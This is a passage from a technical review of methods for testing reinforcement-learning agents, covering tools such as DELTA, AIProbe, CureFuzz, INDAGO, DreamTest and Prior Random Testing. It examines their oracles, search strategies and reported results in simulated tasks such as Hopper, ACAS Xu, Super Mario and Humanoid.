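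DELTA flagged 2,518 starts per environment on average, and its average gain over the best other fuzzer was 50.2%. All the fuzzers used the same challenger and the same condition, so this gain comes from DELTA's search for starts. DELTA favours starts where the challenger has already won by a wide margin, while the other fuzzers look for crashes or unfamiliar behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a challenger is a better oracle than, say, a relaxation.

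The number of flagged starts is also a poor measure of the policy's quality. In Acrobot, the challenger did worse than the tested policy on average but still beat it from 5,450 starts. Two equally good policies that behave differently will each win from some starts, so DELTA could flag thousands of starts for either one.

Because these environments are deterministic, the challenger's run proves that a higher reward was possible from each flagged start. But the improvement may be tiny. In MountainCar, where each step reduces the reward by one point, DELTA flags a policy that takes 130 steps if the challenger takes 129. He and colleagues don't report how large the differences were. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a simulated oracle with adjustable strictness. The oracle compares the value of the agent's action with that of the best action, and it can be set to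 flag even small losses or only significantly worse actions.

Many flagged starts also lead to similar behaviour. He and colleagues grouped the tested policy's trajectories and found only three or four patterns across the 3,752 starts in MountainCar. In Hopper, they found 57 to 1,030 patterns, depending on how similar two trajectories had to be to count as the same.

In a version of Hopper with random wind, He and colleagues ran each policy five times per start and flagged a start only if the challenger's rewards were significantly higher (p < 0.05). They flagged 88 starts on average. If the two policies were equally good, the test would still flag about 48 per 1,000 starts by chance. He and colleagues don't report how many starts they tested, so it is unclear how many of the 88 reveal a real difference.

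### When the challenger loses

He and colleagues claim that if the challenger can't beat the tested policy, that policy is already near-optimal. This doesn't follow, because the challenger learned only from the tested policy's behaviour.

Suppose a highway agent never leaves the right lane, even when stuck behind a slow car with the left lane empty. The logs will contain no lane changes, no matter how many starts the fuzzer tries. BC would copy this behavior, BCQ would stay close to it, and CQL would assign a low value to moving left. The challenger would probably stay behind the slow car too, and DELTA would find no fault. In the extreme case, the challenger is a perfect copy of the policy and ties with it from every start, however bad the policy is.

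DELTA assumes that the tested policy is deterministic, so the logs contain only one action for each state. The challenger can still improve on the policy by combining good parts of different episodes, or by using an action that worked in a similar state. He and colleagues argue that thorough safety testing makes the logs diverse enough for this. Diverse starting states help, for example by placing the highway agent in the left lane, but they don't make the agent try actions it would never choose.

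He and colleagues concede that the challenger may miss real faults in regions the fuzzer hardly explored. They describe DELTA's counts as a lower bound, so a count of zero is compatible with any number of faults.

Their Walker2D results also show that a challenger's average reward is a poor guide to how much the tested policy can improve. The BCQ challengers scored only 2% more than the tested policy, which is within the margin of error. But when He and colleagues trained the tested policy further on the runs the challenger had won, its average reward rose by 12%. A tester who compared only the averages would have thought the policy had little left to gain, whereas DELTA wouldn't have passed the original policy, because the challenger beat it from 1,543 starts.

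The extra training raised the average reward in all five environments. It also reduced the number of crashes that CureFuzz found, for example from 1,184 to 265 in Acrobot and from 154 to 106 in Hopper. This suggests that the flagged starts are useful. However, CureFuzz had also supplied the logs for the challenger, so a different fuzzer might not find fewer crashes.

None of these experiments tests the claim about near-optimal policies. One could test it by giving DELTA a policy with a known flaw, such as never changing lanes, and checking whether the challenger learns to do better.

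### A planner that looks for any solution

A planner doesn't depend on the tested policy's experience. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) present AIProbe, a tool that uses a planner to separate agent errors from environment errors, which are failures on impossible tasks.

To use AIProbe, a person first writes a template that lists the properties of the environment, its objects and its agents, and specifies which can change and within what limits. AIProbe then chooses values by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 100 samples, it divides the range of each variable into 100 equal intervals and uses each interval once. This covers every range evenly without a mutation operator, but writing the template requires many of the same decisions as designing an operator.

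For each configuration, AIProbe generates tasks with a start and a goal. The planner then tries sequences of actions in the simulator, without using the policy or its reward. It sets the length of these sequences by dividing each variable's range into intervals and counting how many separate the start from the goal. In one grid-game example, the start and goal are 59 intervals apart horizontally and 65 vertically, so the planner tries random sequences of 59 + 65 = 124 actions. If a sequence leads to an unsafe state, the planner goes back and tries another.

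AIProbe reports an agent error if the planner succeeds where the agent fails, and attributes the failure to the environment if the planner finds no solution. The planner accepts any safe route to the goal, however long, so AIProbe can't detect wasteful behaviour, which DELTA can detect.

The table gives average results for 10,000 generated tasks per environment. In Lava, the agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In Flappy Bird, it has to steer a bird through gaps between pipes.

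| Environment | Solved by the planner | Judged impossible | Agent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Coop Navi | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

In Lava, the agent completed every task that the planner could solve, so AIProbe found no faults. A tester who counted every failure as a fault would have reported about 6,800.

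Mehta and colleagues also tested agents with planted defects. Hiding the other agents' positions in Coop Navi raised the number of agent errors from 98 to 4,688, but hiding the distance to the other aircraft in ACAS Xu lowered it from 263 to 120. Mehta and colleagues explain that the altered ACAS Xu agents flew faster and so avoided some collisions. The ACAS Xu numbers should be read with some caution, because another comparison in the paper lists only 54 failures of any kind for the unaltered agent.

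### Where the planner runs out of time

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. The highway game has five actions, so a drive of 24 steps has 5²⁴ possible sequences, or about 60 quadrillion. A planner can skip most of them by recognising states it has already visited, but this helps less when positions and speeds vary continuously.

In Flappy Bird, the planner reached its 90-minute limit on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. Those unsuccessful searches would take about 480 days if run one after another. AIProbe can't classify the agent's failures on these tasks, which may be the most interesting ones if tasks that are hard for the planner are also hard for the policy.

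An "impossible" verdict is also less certain than a "solvable" one. The planner tries a limited number of random sequences, so it may miss a solution. AIProbe is supposed to confirm its failures with breadth-first search, which tries all sequences in order of length. But when Mehta and colleagues compared the two methods on Flappy Bird with a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's planner classified 817 tasks as impossible and breadth-first search only 20. Breadth-first search ran out of time on most of the others. If some of the 817 tasks have solutions, AIProbe attributes to the environment what may be agent errors.

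AIProbe also requires a deterministic simulator. In BipedalWalker, small rounding errors in the physics engine can make the same actions lead to different results, so Mehta and colleagues couldn't use the planner there. The robot failed on 7,880 of the 10,000 generated courses, but nobody knows how many of those courses were passable. Random terrain often puts hurdles next to each other, which the MDPFuzz operator was designed to prevent.

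Extending the planner to random events would give it an unfair advantage, because it could undo a move once the outcome is known, which no policy can do. On the highway, it could move left, reach a state where a fast car is about to enter that lane, then return to the state before the move and stay on the right.

### Testing near the points of no return

AIProbe has to search again for every task. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) searches for one successful run and then tests the policy at dangerous points along it. The paper applies this method to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

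Their program uses depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it can and goes back when it reaches an unsafe state, such as Mario losing a life. The first run that completes the level becomes the reference trace, even if it isn't an especially good run.

The search also identifies dangerous situations. Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy will certainly reach an unsafe state from there. A boundary state isn't bad, but at least one action in it can lead to a bad state. Suppose Mario is at the edge of a pit, where jumping takes him across and running makes him fall. If the search tries running first, it has to go back to the edge and try jumping, so it records the edge as a boundary state.

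To test a policy, the program replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then lets the policy play for 40 steps. The policy fails if Mario loses a life. Nobody has to choose the dangerous positions by hand or write a validity rule for them, because the reference trace continued safely from each one. That safe continuation proves that the policy could have survived if the game is deterministic, but if the game has random events, it proves only that survival was possible, and the chance may have been small.

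Tappler and colleagues also created two larger sets of tests. In one, the policy takes over slightly before or after each boundary state, but always on the reference trace. The other goes back k steps from the boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With five actions and k = 2, this gives 25 tests per boundary state. Some of these sequences may make Mario run into the pit. If he is still falling when the policy takes over, the test counts as valid because the game hasn't ended, but no policy could pass it.

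After 80,000 training episodes, an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the basic boundary tests. The agent with the most available actions failed 38%. Moving the handover point by a few steps exposed failures at two boundary states that the basic tests had missed.

Random events make the search more expensive, because the program has to repeat each action to see its possible results. If the least likely result has probability p, Tappler and colleagues calculate the number of repetitions for a confidence level c as

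log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 attempts. They say this ensures a probability of at least c of seeing every possible result, but the formula only guarantees that probability for each result separately. If an action has ten equally likely results, the chance of seeing all ten in 22 attempts is about 30%.

The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents took several days on a computing cluster. The search was fast partly because Tappler and colleagues used knowledge of the game to limit it to running and jumping right, which is enough to complete most levels. They also suggest ignoring the game clock so that the search can recognise situations it has already reached. A task that requires detours or waiting would need different actions and probably a much longer search.

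The reference trace can also provide a standard for performance. Tappler and colleagues mutated its sequence of actions by inserting, removing, changing or appending moves, and kept the sequences that earned high rewards or reached new states. These operators contain nothing specific to Mario, because they work on the run as a list of actions. The program then replayed part of each mutated run, let the policy take over and compared the policy's final reward with the mutated run's. When the policy took over early in the level, only the fully trained agent with the fewest actions earned more than the mutated runs.

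## Learned models that choose or generate test inputs

A reference policy or planner helps judge a test, but the tester still needs inputs, which learned models can help find. Some models score inputs to decide which ones existing mutation operators should change. Others replace the operators and generate or select complete inputs. Both kinds can reduce the number of simulator runs needed, but they are limited to variables and ranges that a person has chosen.

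### Novelty as a prediction error

CureFuzz guides mutations. As *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* explains, it reuses the mutation code from MDPFuzz but measures novelty with two small neural networks instead of mixture models. The target network T has random weights that never change. The predictor network P learns to imitate T on the states that the fuzzer encounters. The novelty of a state s is the predictor's error:

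E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

The target T's output is arbitrary but fixed for each state, so the predictor P can learn it. Suppose each network outputs a single number, and T outputs 0.8 for a highway state with two cars side by side. If P has not been trained on similar states, it might output 0.3, a squared error of 0.25. After training on a few such states, it might output 0.7, which reduces the squared error to 0.01. The novelty of an episode is the average squared error over its states.

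CureFuzz selects seeds with probability proportional to their "energy":

energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

Here r is the total reward and i is the novelty. To get d, CureFuzz slightly changes the start of an episode and measures how far apart the original and changed episodes end. Someone has to choose the scaling factors α, β and γ, which weight the terms.

That choice can leave the novelty term with almost no effect. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found no values in the CureFuzz paper and noticed that the published code differs from the paper's formulas. They rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and used α = 5, β = 0.01 and γ = 1. With these values, raising a seed's novelty from 0 to 1 would raise the second term in the formula above only from 1 to 1.01. Novelty would still affect which inputs CureFuzz keeps because, like MDPFuzz,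 it keeps inputs that are novel enough or that lower the reward.

The table shows the average number of crashes in twelve hours of fuzzing, as reported in the original evaluation of CureFuzz. G-Model is the diffusion-based generator described below.

| Task | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without the novelty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
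| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

The comparison between CureFuzz and MDPFuzz partly measures speed. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz spent 0.97 seconds per test on its own calculations, while CureFuzz spent 0.011. At that rate, MDPFuzz could run at most about 44,500 tests in twelve hours, even if the episodes took no time. The evaluation also left out random testing, which found more crashes than CureFuzz in all three tasks when Kang and colleagues compared them.

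The last column is better evidence for the novelty score, because removing the score doesn't slow the fuzzer down. But removing the score also removes one of the two reasons for keeping a mutated input, so the reduced version may have performed worse because of a smaller pool as well as worse choices.

CureFuzz does not change the mutation operators or their hand-set limits. Its repair experiment also required a person to inspect the crashes and work out which actions would have avoided them. Fine-tuning on the crashes then reduced the number that CureFuzz found in ACAS Xu by 73%.

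### Generating inputs from noise

A generative model can produce a whole configuration at once, without a seed or a mutation step. G-Model, presented in *Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies*, uses a diffusion model for this. A standard diffusion model learns from examples that a program has mixed with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is an ordinary configuration. The factor ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases, so x_t gradually turns from a configuration into pure noise. A network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate a new configuration, the program starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step.

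G-Model learns from ordinary, randomly sampled test inputs. It also runs the policy on the configurations it generates and measures how much each episode's final state differs from earlier final states. This novelty score steers the generator, which G-Model retrains every round, towards configurations that lead to new final states. Because the score covers only final states, it does not distinguish two highway crashes that end in the same position, even if one followed a lane change and the other late braking.

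Training a generator on ordinary inputs may help keep its outputs valid. If no two cars overlap in the training examples, the generator will mostly keep them apart without anyone writing a rule. But an accurate generator also reproduces the frequencies in its training examples. If one training configuration in 1,000 has both lanes blocked, about five in 5,000 generated ones will too. The novelty score can raise that share, but it does this by moving the generator away from the examples it learned validity from.

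This seems to have caused trouble in practice. Lin and colleagues found that training didn't converge and that G-Model produced configurations outside the permitted ranges. They moved each of these to the nearest edge of the range, following a fix from G-Model's developers. In MountainCar, the failures lay well inside the ranges, and G-Model found a failure in only one of 20 runs, although each run allowed up to 100,000 tests. In Coop Navi, where G-Model beat CureFuzz in the table above, most of its crashes had agents near the edge of the playing field.

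If the ordinary inputs used to train a generator come from a random sampler, someone has already chosen the variables and ranges and dealt with invalid combinations. The tester could use that sampler directly, so training the generator is worthwhile only if it finds failures faster. Kang and colleagues found that the generative method needed far more iterations per unique crash than the mutation-based fuzzers did.

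A generator has a clearer advantage for images, where random changes rarely work and nobody can specify which pixel values make a photograph realistic. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) applies diffusion models to vision networks for this reason. Most policy tests start from a short list of numbers, and simple random changes to those numbers work much better.

### Predicting failures from the training log

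Training an agent produces thousands of episodes, and a program can record the configuration and outcome of each. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses this log to train a surrogate model, which predicts the outcome of a test without running the simulator. The surrogate is a small neural network f with

f(c) ≈ P(failure | c)

for a configuration c. INDAGO searches for configurations with a high predicted probability of failure and runs only those in the simulator.

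The search usually starts from configurations that failed during training. A genetic algorithm can mutate and recombine them, or a hill climber can change the variable that affects the prediction most. For example, if turning a parked car slightly raises the predicted probability of failure from 0.30 to 0.36, while moving the car slightly raises it only to 0.31, the hill climber would turn the car.

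A search that only maximizes the predicted probability of failure tends to keep finding the same weakness. Bartlett and colleagues therefore have INDAGO-Nexus, the diversity search for the parking task mentioned earlier, also favor candidates that are far from the tests already selected, measured for example by average Euclidean distance. The search keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives, then selects either the one most likely to cause a failure or a good compromise between the two objectives.

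In a self-driving task on small simulated race tracks, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 5.5 kinds of failure, compared with 3 for INDAGO. For a humanoid robot, both found only one. Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure up to 67% sooner than INDAGO. That result is less convincing because INDAGO's times hardly varied across 50 runs. In the parking task, their median was 150.53 and the middle half spanned only 0.03. Times to a random event should vary much more, so a fixed time limit may have determined INDAGO's times.

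INDAGO-Nexus uses a learned surrogate but still mutates configurations with handwritten operators. The operators differ for real numbers, whole numbers, yes-or-no values and categories. For the list of parked cars, they add, remove or change an entry, and a repair step written by hand for each task then makes the configuration valid.

### Imagining the episode

INDAGO's surrogate goes straight from the configuration to the outcome, so it makes no use of what happened in between. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, train a world model on the complete log instead. A world model predicts how the environment changes after each action, which lets DreamTest imagine an episode without running the simulator or the policy:

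1. Turn the configuration into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. Predict the agent's next action.
3. Update the hidden state, using that action and the original configuration.
4. Predict the probability that the episode ends here, and the probability that it is a failure if it does.
5. Return to step 2 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

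DreamTest imagines K episodes for each configuration c, which differ because the updates are partly random. Let d_{k,t} be the predicted probability that episode k ends at step t if it has lasted that long, and let y_{k,t} be the predicted failure score at that step. The probability of reaching step t − 1 without ending is S_{k,t−1}, so the configuration's score is

s(c) = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t S_{k,t−1} · d_{k,t} · y_{k,t}

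Suppose an imagined drive lasts at most three steps, with failure scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 at the three steps. The chance of ending is 0.1 at the first step and, if the drive continues, 0.5 at the second. The drive ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at the third with the remaining 0.45. Its overall score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.56.

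The weights matter because DreamTest learns the failure score only from the last step of each logged episode. The score may be meaningless at other steps, so a high score in the middle of an episode should count only if the episode could end there. When Xu and colleagues used the highest score from any step instead, the surrogate did significantly worse in all three tasks.

They scored the surrogate's predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged configurations that fail, and recall is the share of failures that the surrogate flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the tester lowers the threshold until every failure is flagged. A random ranking would have an area about equal to the overall failure rate.

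For the second part of the table, each method proposed 50 configurations, which Xu and colleagues ran in the simulator. They averaged the predictions of ten surrogates of the same type and chose the best search algorithm for each surrogate type in each task. DonkeyCar is the race-track task.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall failure rate | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
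| Prediction score, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Prediction score, best other surrogate | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| **Gain in prediction** | **97%** | **12%** | **39%** |
| Novel failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Novel failures in 50 tests, best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| **Gain in novel failures** | **29%** | **22%** | **79%** |

Neither gain on Humanoid is statistically significant. Imagining the episode hardly helps there, because the robot's starting pose and speed largely determine whether it falls. In DonkeyCar, where a crash may depend on a bend much further along the track, a classifier without the imagined episode scored 0.177 on the original log labels, compared with 0.393 for the full method.

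The gains in novel failures depend on the search algorithm. Hill climbing was best for DreamTest in Parking, but in DonkeyCar, ranking 3,000 random configurations found 12.2 novel failures, compared with 3.8 for the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures in total, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest identified one dangerous range of configurations so precisely that the search never left it. A less accurate surrogate found 6.7 novel failures with the genetic algorithm.

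A failure can count as "novel" if one number differs in the fourth decimal place, so the requirement is as weak as "unique" was in the comparison of fuzzers. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the failed episodes by behaviour, using every number of groups from 2 to 40. With ranking, DreamTest's failures covered the most groups in nearly every case, which is better evidence of variety than novelty alone.

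Whether DreamTest saves time depends on the simulator's speed. Training ten models for Parking one after another takes about 200 minutes, and the hill-climbing search takes another 30 to 60. With a failure rate of 1.4%, random testing would need about 1,040 episodes to find 14.5 failures, so it would finish sooner than DreamTest if an episode took less than about 14 seconds. For a slow simulator or a physical robot, DreamTest could save a lot of time, especially since the tester can reuse the trained models.

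### Logged failures that no longer fail

The log records an agent that was still learning. The finished agent may succeed on a configuration that it failed early in training, which makes the recorded label out of date. Earlier evaluations of these surrogates treated the labels as correct. Xu and colleagues checked the labels by running the finished agents on the logged configurations.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
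| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configurations run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Changed from failure to pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Changed from pass to failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Labels changed | 2.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

The percentages look small because most configurations passed both times. If the logged failure rates also hold for the configurations in the table, about 60% of the configurations recorded as failures in Parking and Humanoid, and about 38% of those in DonkeyCar, no longer failed. A search that starts from recorded failures may therefore start mostly from configurations the agent can now handle.

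Only the Parking results clearly fit the explanation that the agent improved, since its failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. In Humanoid, the changes in the two directions almost cancel out, as random variation between runs would produce. In DonkeyCar, the finished agent failed slightly more often than expected from the log. Because Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, they can't tell changes in the agent apart from chance.

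Rerunning only the recorded failures would take few episodes (132 for Parking). It would remove the stale failures but miss configurations that used to pass and now fail, which outnumbered the stale failures in DonkeyCar. DreamTest also learns the agent's actions from the old log, so the driver it simulates is partly an earlier version of the agent. Xu and colleagues plan to use the real policy in future work.

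### Testing the edges first

Prior Random Testing (PRT) needs no log or learned model. Lin and colleagues designed it for agents that rarely fail, because their rewards may give a fuzzer no guidance. In CartPole, every successful episode earns 500 points, so an agent that nearly drops the pole scores the same as one that keeps it still.

PRT puts each new test as far as possible from the existing ones. Suppose the distance to the car ahead can be from 10 to 50 metres, and the tester has tried 24 and 40. A test at 32, the midpoint between them, would be 8 metres from the nearest existing test. A test at 50 would be 10 metres from it, and a test at 10 would be 14 metres from it, so PRT tries 10 next. The rule favours edges because a point there has neighbours on only one side.

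Finding the emptiest spot for many variables at once is very hard, so PRT sets one variable at a time. It picks the variable with the largest gap and chooses a value there. It then looks only at existing tests with a similar value, finds the largest gap among the remaining variables, and continues until the configuration is complete. Within a gap, the value is

value = m ± w · u^λ

where m is the middle of the gap, w is half its width and u is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, every value in the gap is equally likely. Lin and colleagues set λ to 20, which puts 89% of values within a tenth of w from the middle. If the largest gap is at an edge, PRT uses the edge itself as m.

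The person using PRT has to say where failures are likely. Lin and colleagues assumed that the hardest starts lie at the edges in CartPole, LunarLander and Humanoid, where the cart, spacecraft or robot begins furthest from a stable state. For MountainCar, they assumed that the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley with no speed, in the middle of both ranges. They therefore used a mapping that swaps the edges and the middle. (Kang and colleagues gave this same start as an example of an invalid one, but Lin and colleagues checked that the hardest starts can be solved.)

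The table gives the average number of tests needed to find the first failure.

| Method | CartPole | LunarLander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | Over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT needed 87% fewer tests than random testing in CartPole and LunarLander, 80% fewer in MountainCar and 58% fewer in Humanoid. The claim that it always needs less than half as many depends on an unusually high count for random testing in Humanoid. In a separate run of 100,000 random tests, the Humanoid agent failed 112 times, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, rather than 1,261. Compared with 893, PRT needs 41% fewer tests.

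PRT's assumption was wrong in MountainCar, where the failures were near position −0.3, partway up the slope from the valley floor at about −0.5. PRT still beat random testing, but MDPFuzz needed less than a quarter as many tests because the low rewards around the failures guided its search to them.

PRT's assumption resembles a relaxation in reverse, since both depend on knowing which changes make a task harder. But PRT is a safer use of partial knowledge, because a false assumption only wastes tests, while a false relaxation can make a tester report a fault that doesn't exist. PRT also limits the waste by spreading its tests evenly, so it eventually tests the rest of the range.

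The edges are a poor guess when difficulty depends on timing. Suppose a fast car approaches from behind in the left lane of the highway. If it starts 10 metres back, the agent waits for it to pass, and if it starts 100 metres back, the agent has time to move left. The agent might misjudge only a car that starts about 40 metres back. PRT would test the two easy cases first, and the tester would have to know about the difficult one to choose a better mapping.

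### The limits around the search

All these methods search over the values of a configuration vector that a person designed. In Parking, the vector's 24 numbers give the target space, the agent's starting position and heading, and which of 20 spaces are occupied. None of these numbers represents a pedestrian, so no search can find a test that includes one.

Researchers also choose how far each variable can range. For Humanoid, Xu and colleagues used 47 numbers for the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and body, each within 0.03 of a reference pose. Lin and colleagues also used 47 numbers but allowed a deviation of only 0.01. Tripling the range of every variable makes the space 3⁴⁷, or about 3 × 10²², times as large. Neither search could find a failure that starts with one joint 0.05 away from the reference pose.

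Changing a range can make some tests impossible to pass. Lin and colleagues changed the ranges for CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar, then needed a separate agent for each task to check that every failure was avoidable. PRT also treats the variables as independent, so the tester again needs validity rules to filter out any invalid combinations.

The failure condition is handwritten too, and a surrogate learns to predict failure as that condition defines it. The Humanoid robot passed in the DreamTest study if it stayed upright for 300 steps, but it had to last 1,000 steps in the PRT study. A robot that always fell at step 400 would pass every test in the DreamTest study, and a surrogate trained on that study's log would correctly predict no failures under the 300-step condition.

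A new variable, such as the slope of the ground, would be easier to add to PRT than to INDAGO or DreamTest. PRT could start with the steepest slope immediately. INDAGO and DreamTest would first need a new log, because training episodes on flat ground contain no evidence about how the robot behaves on a hill.
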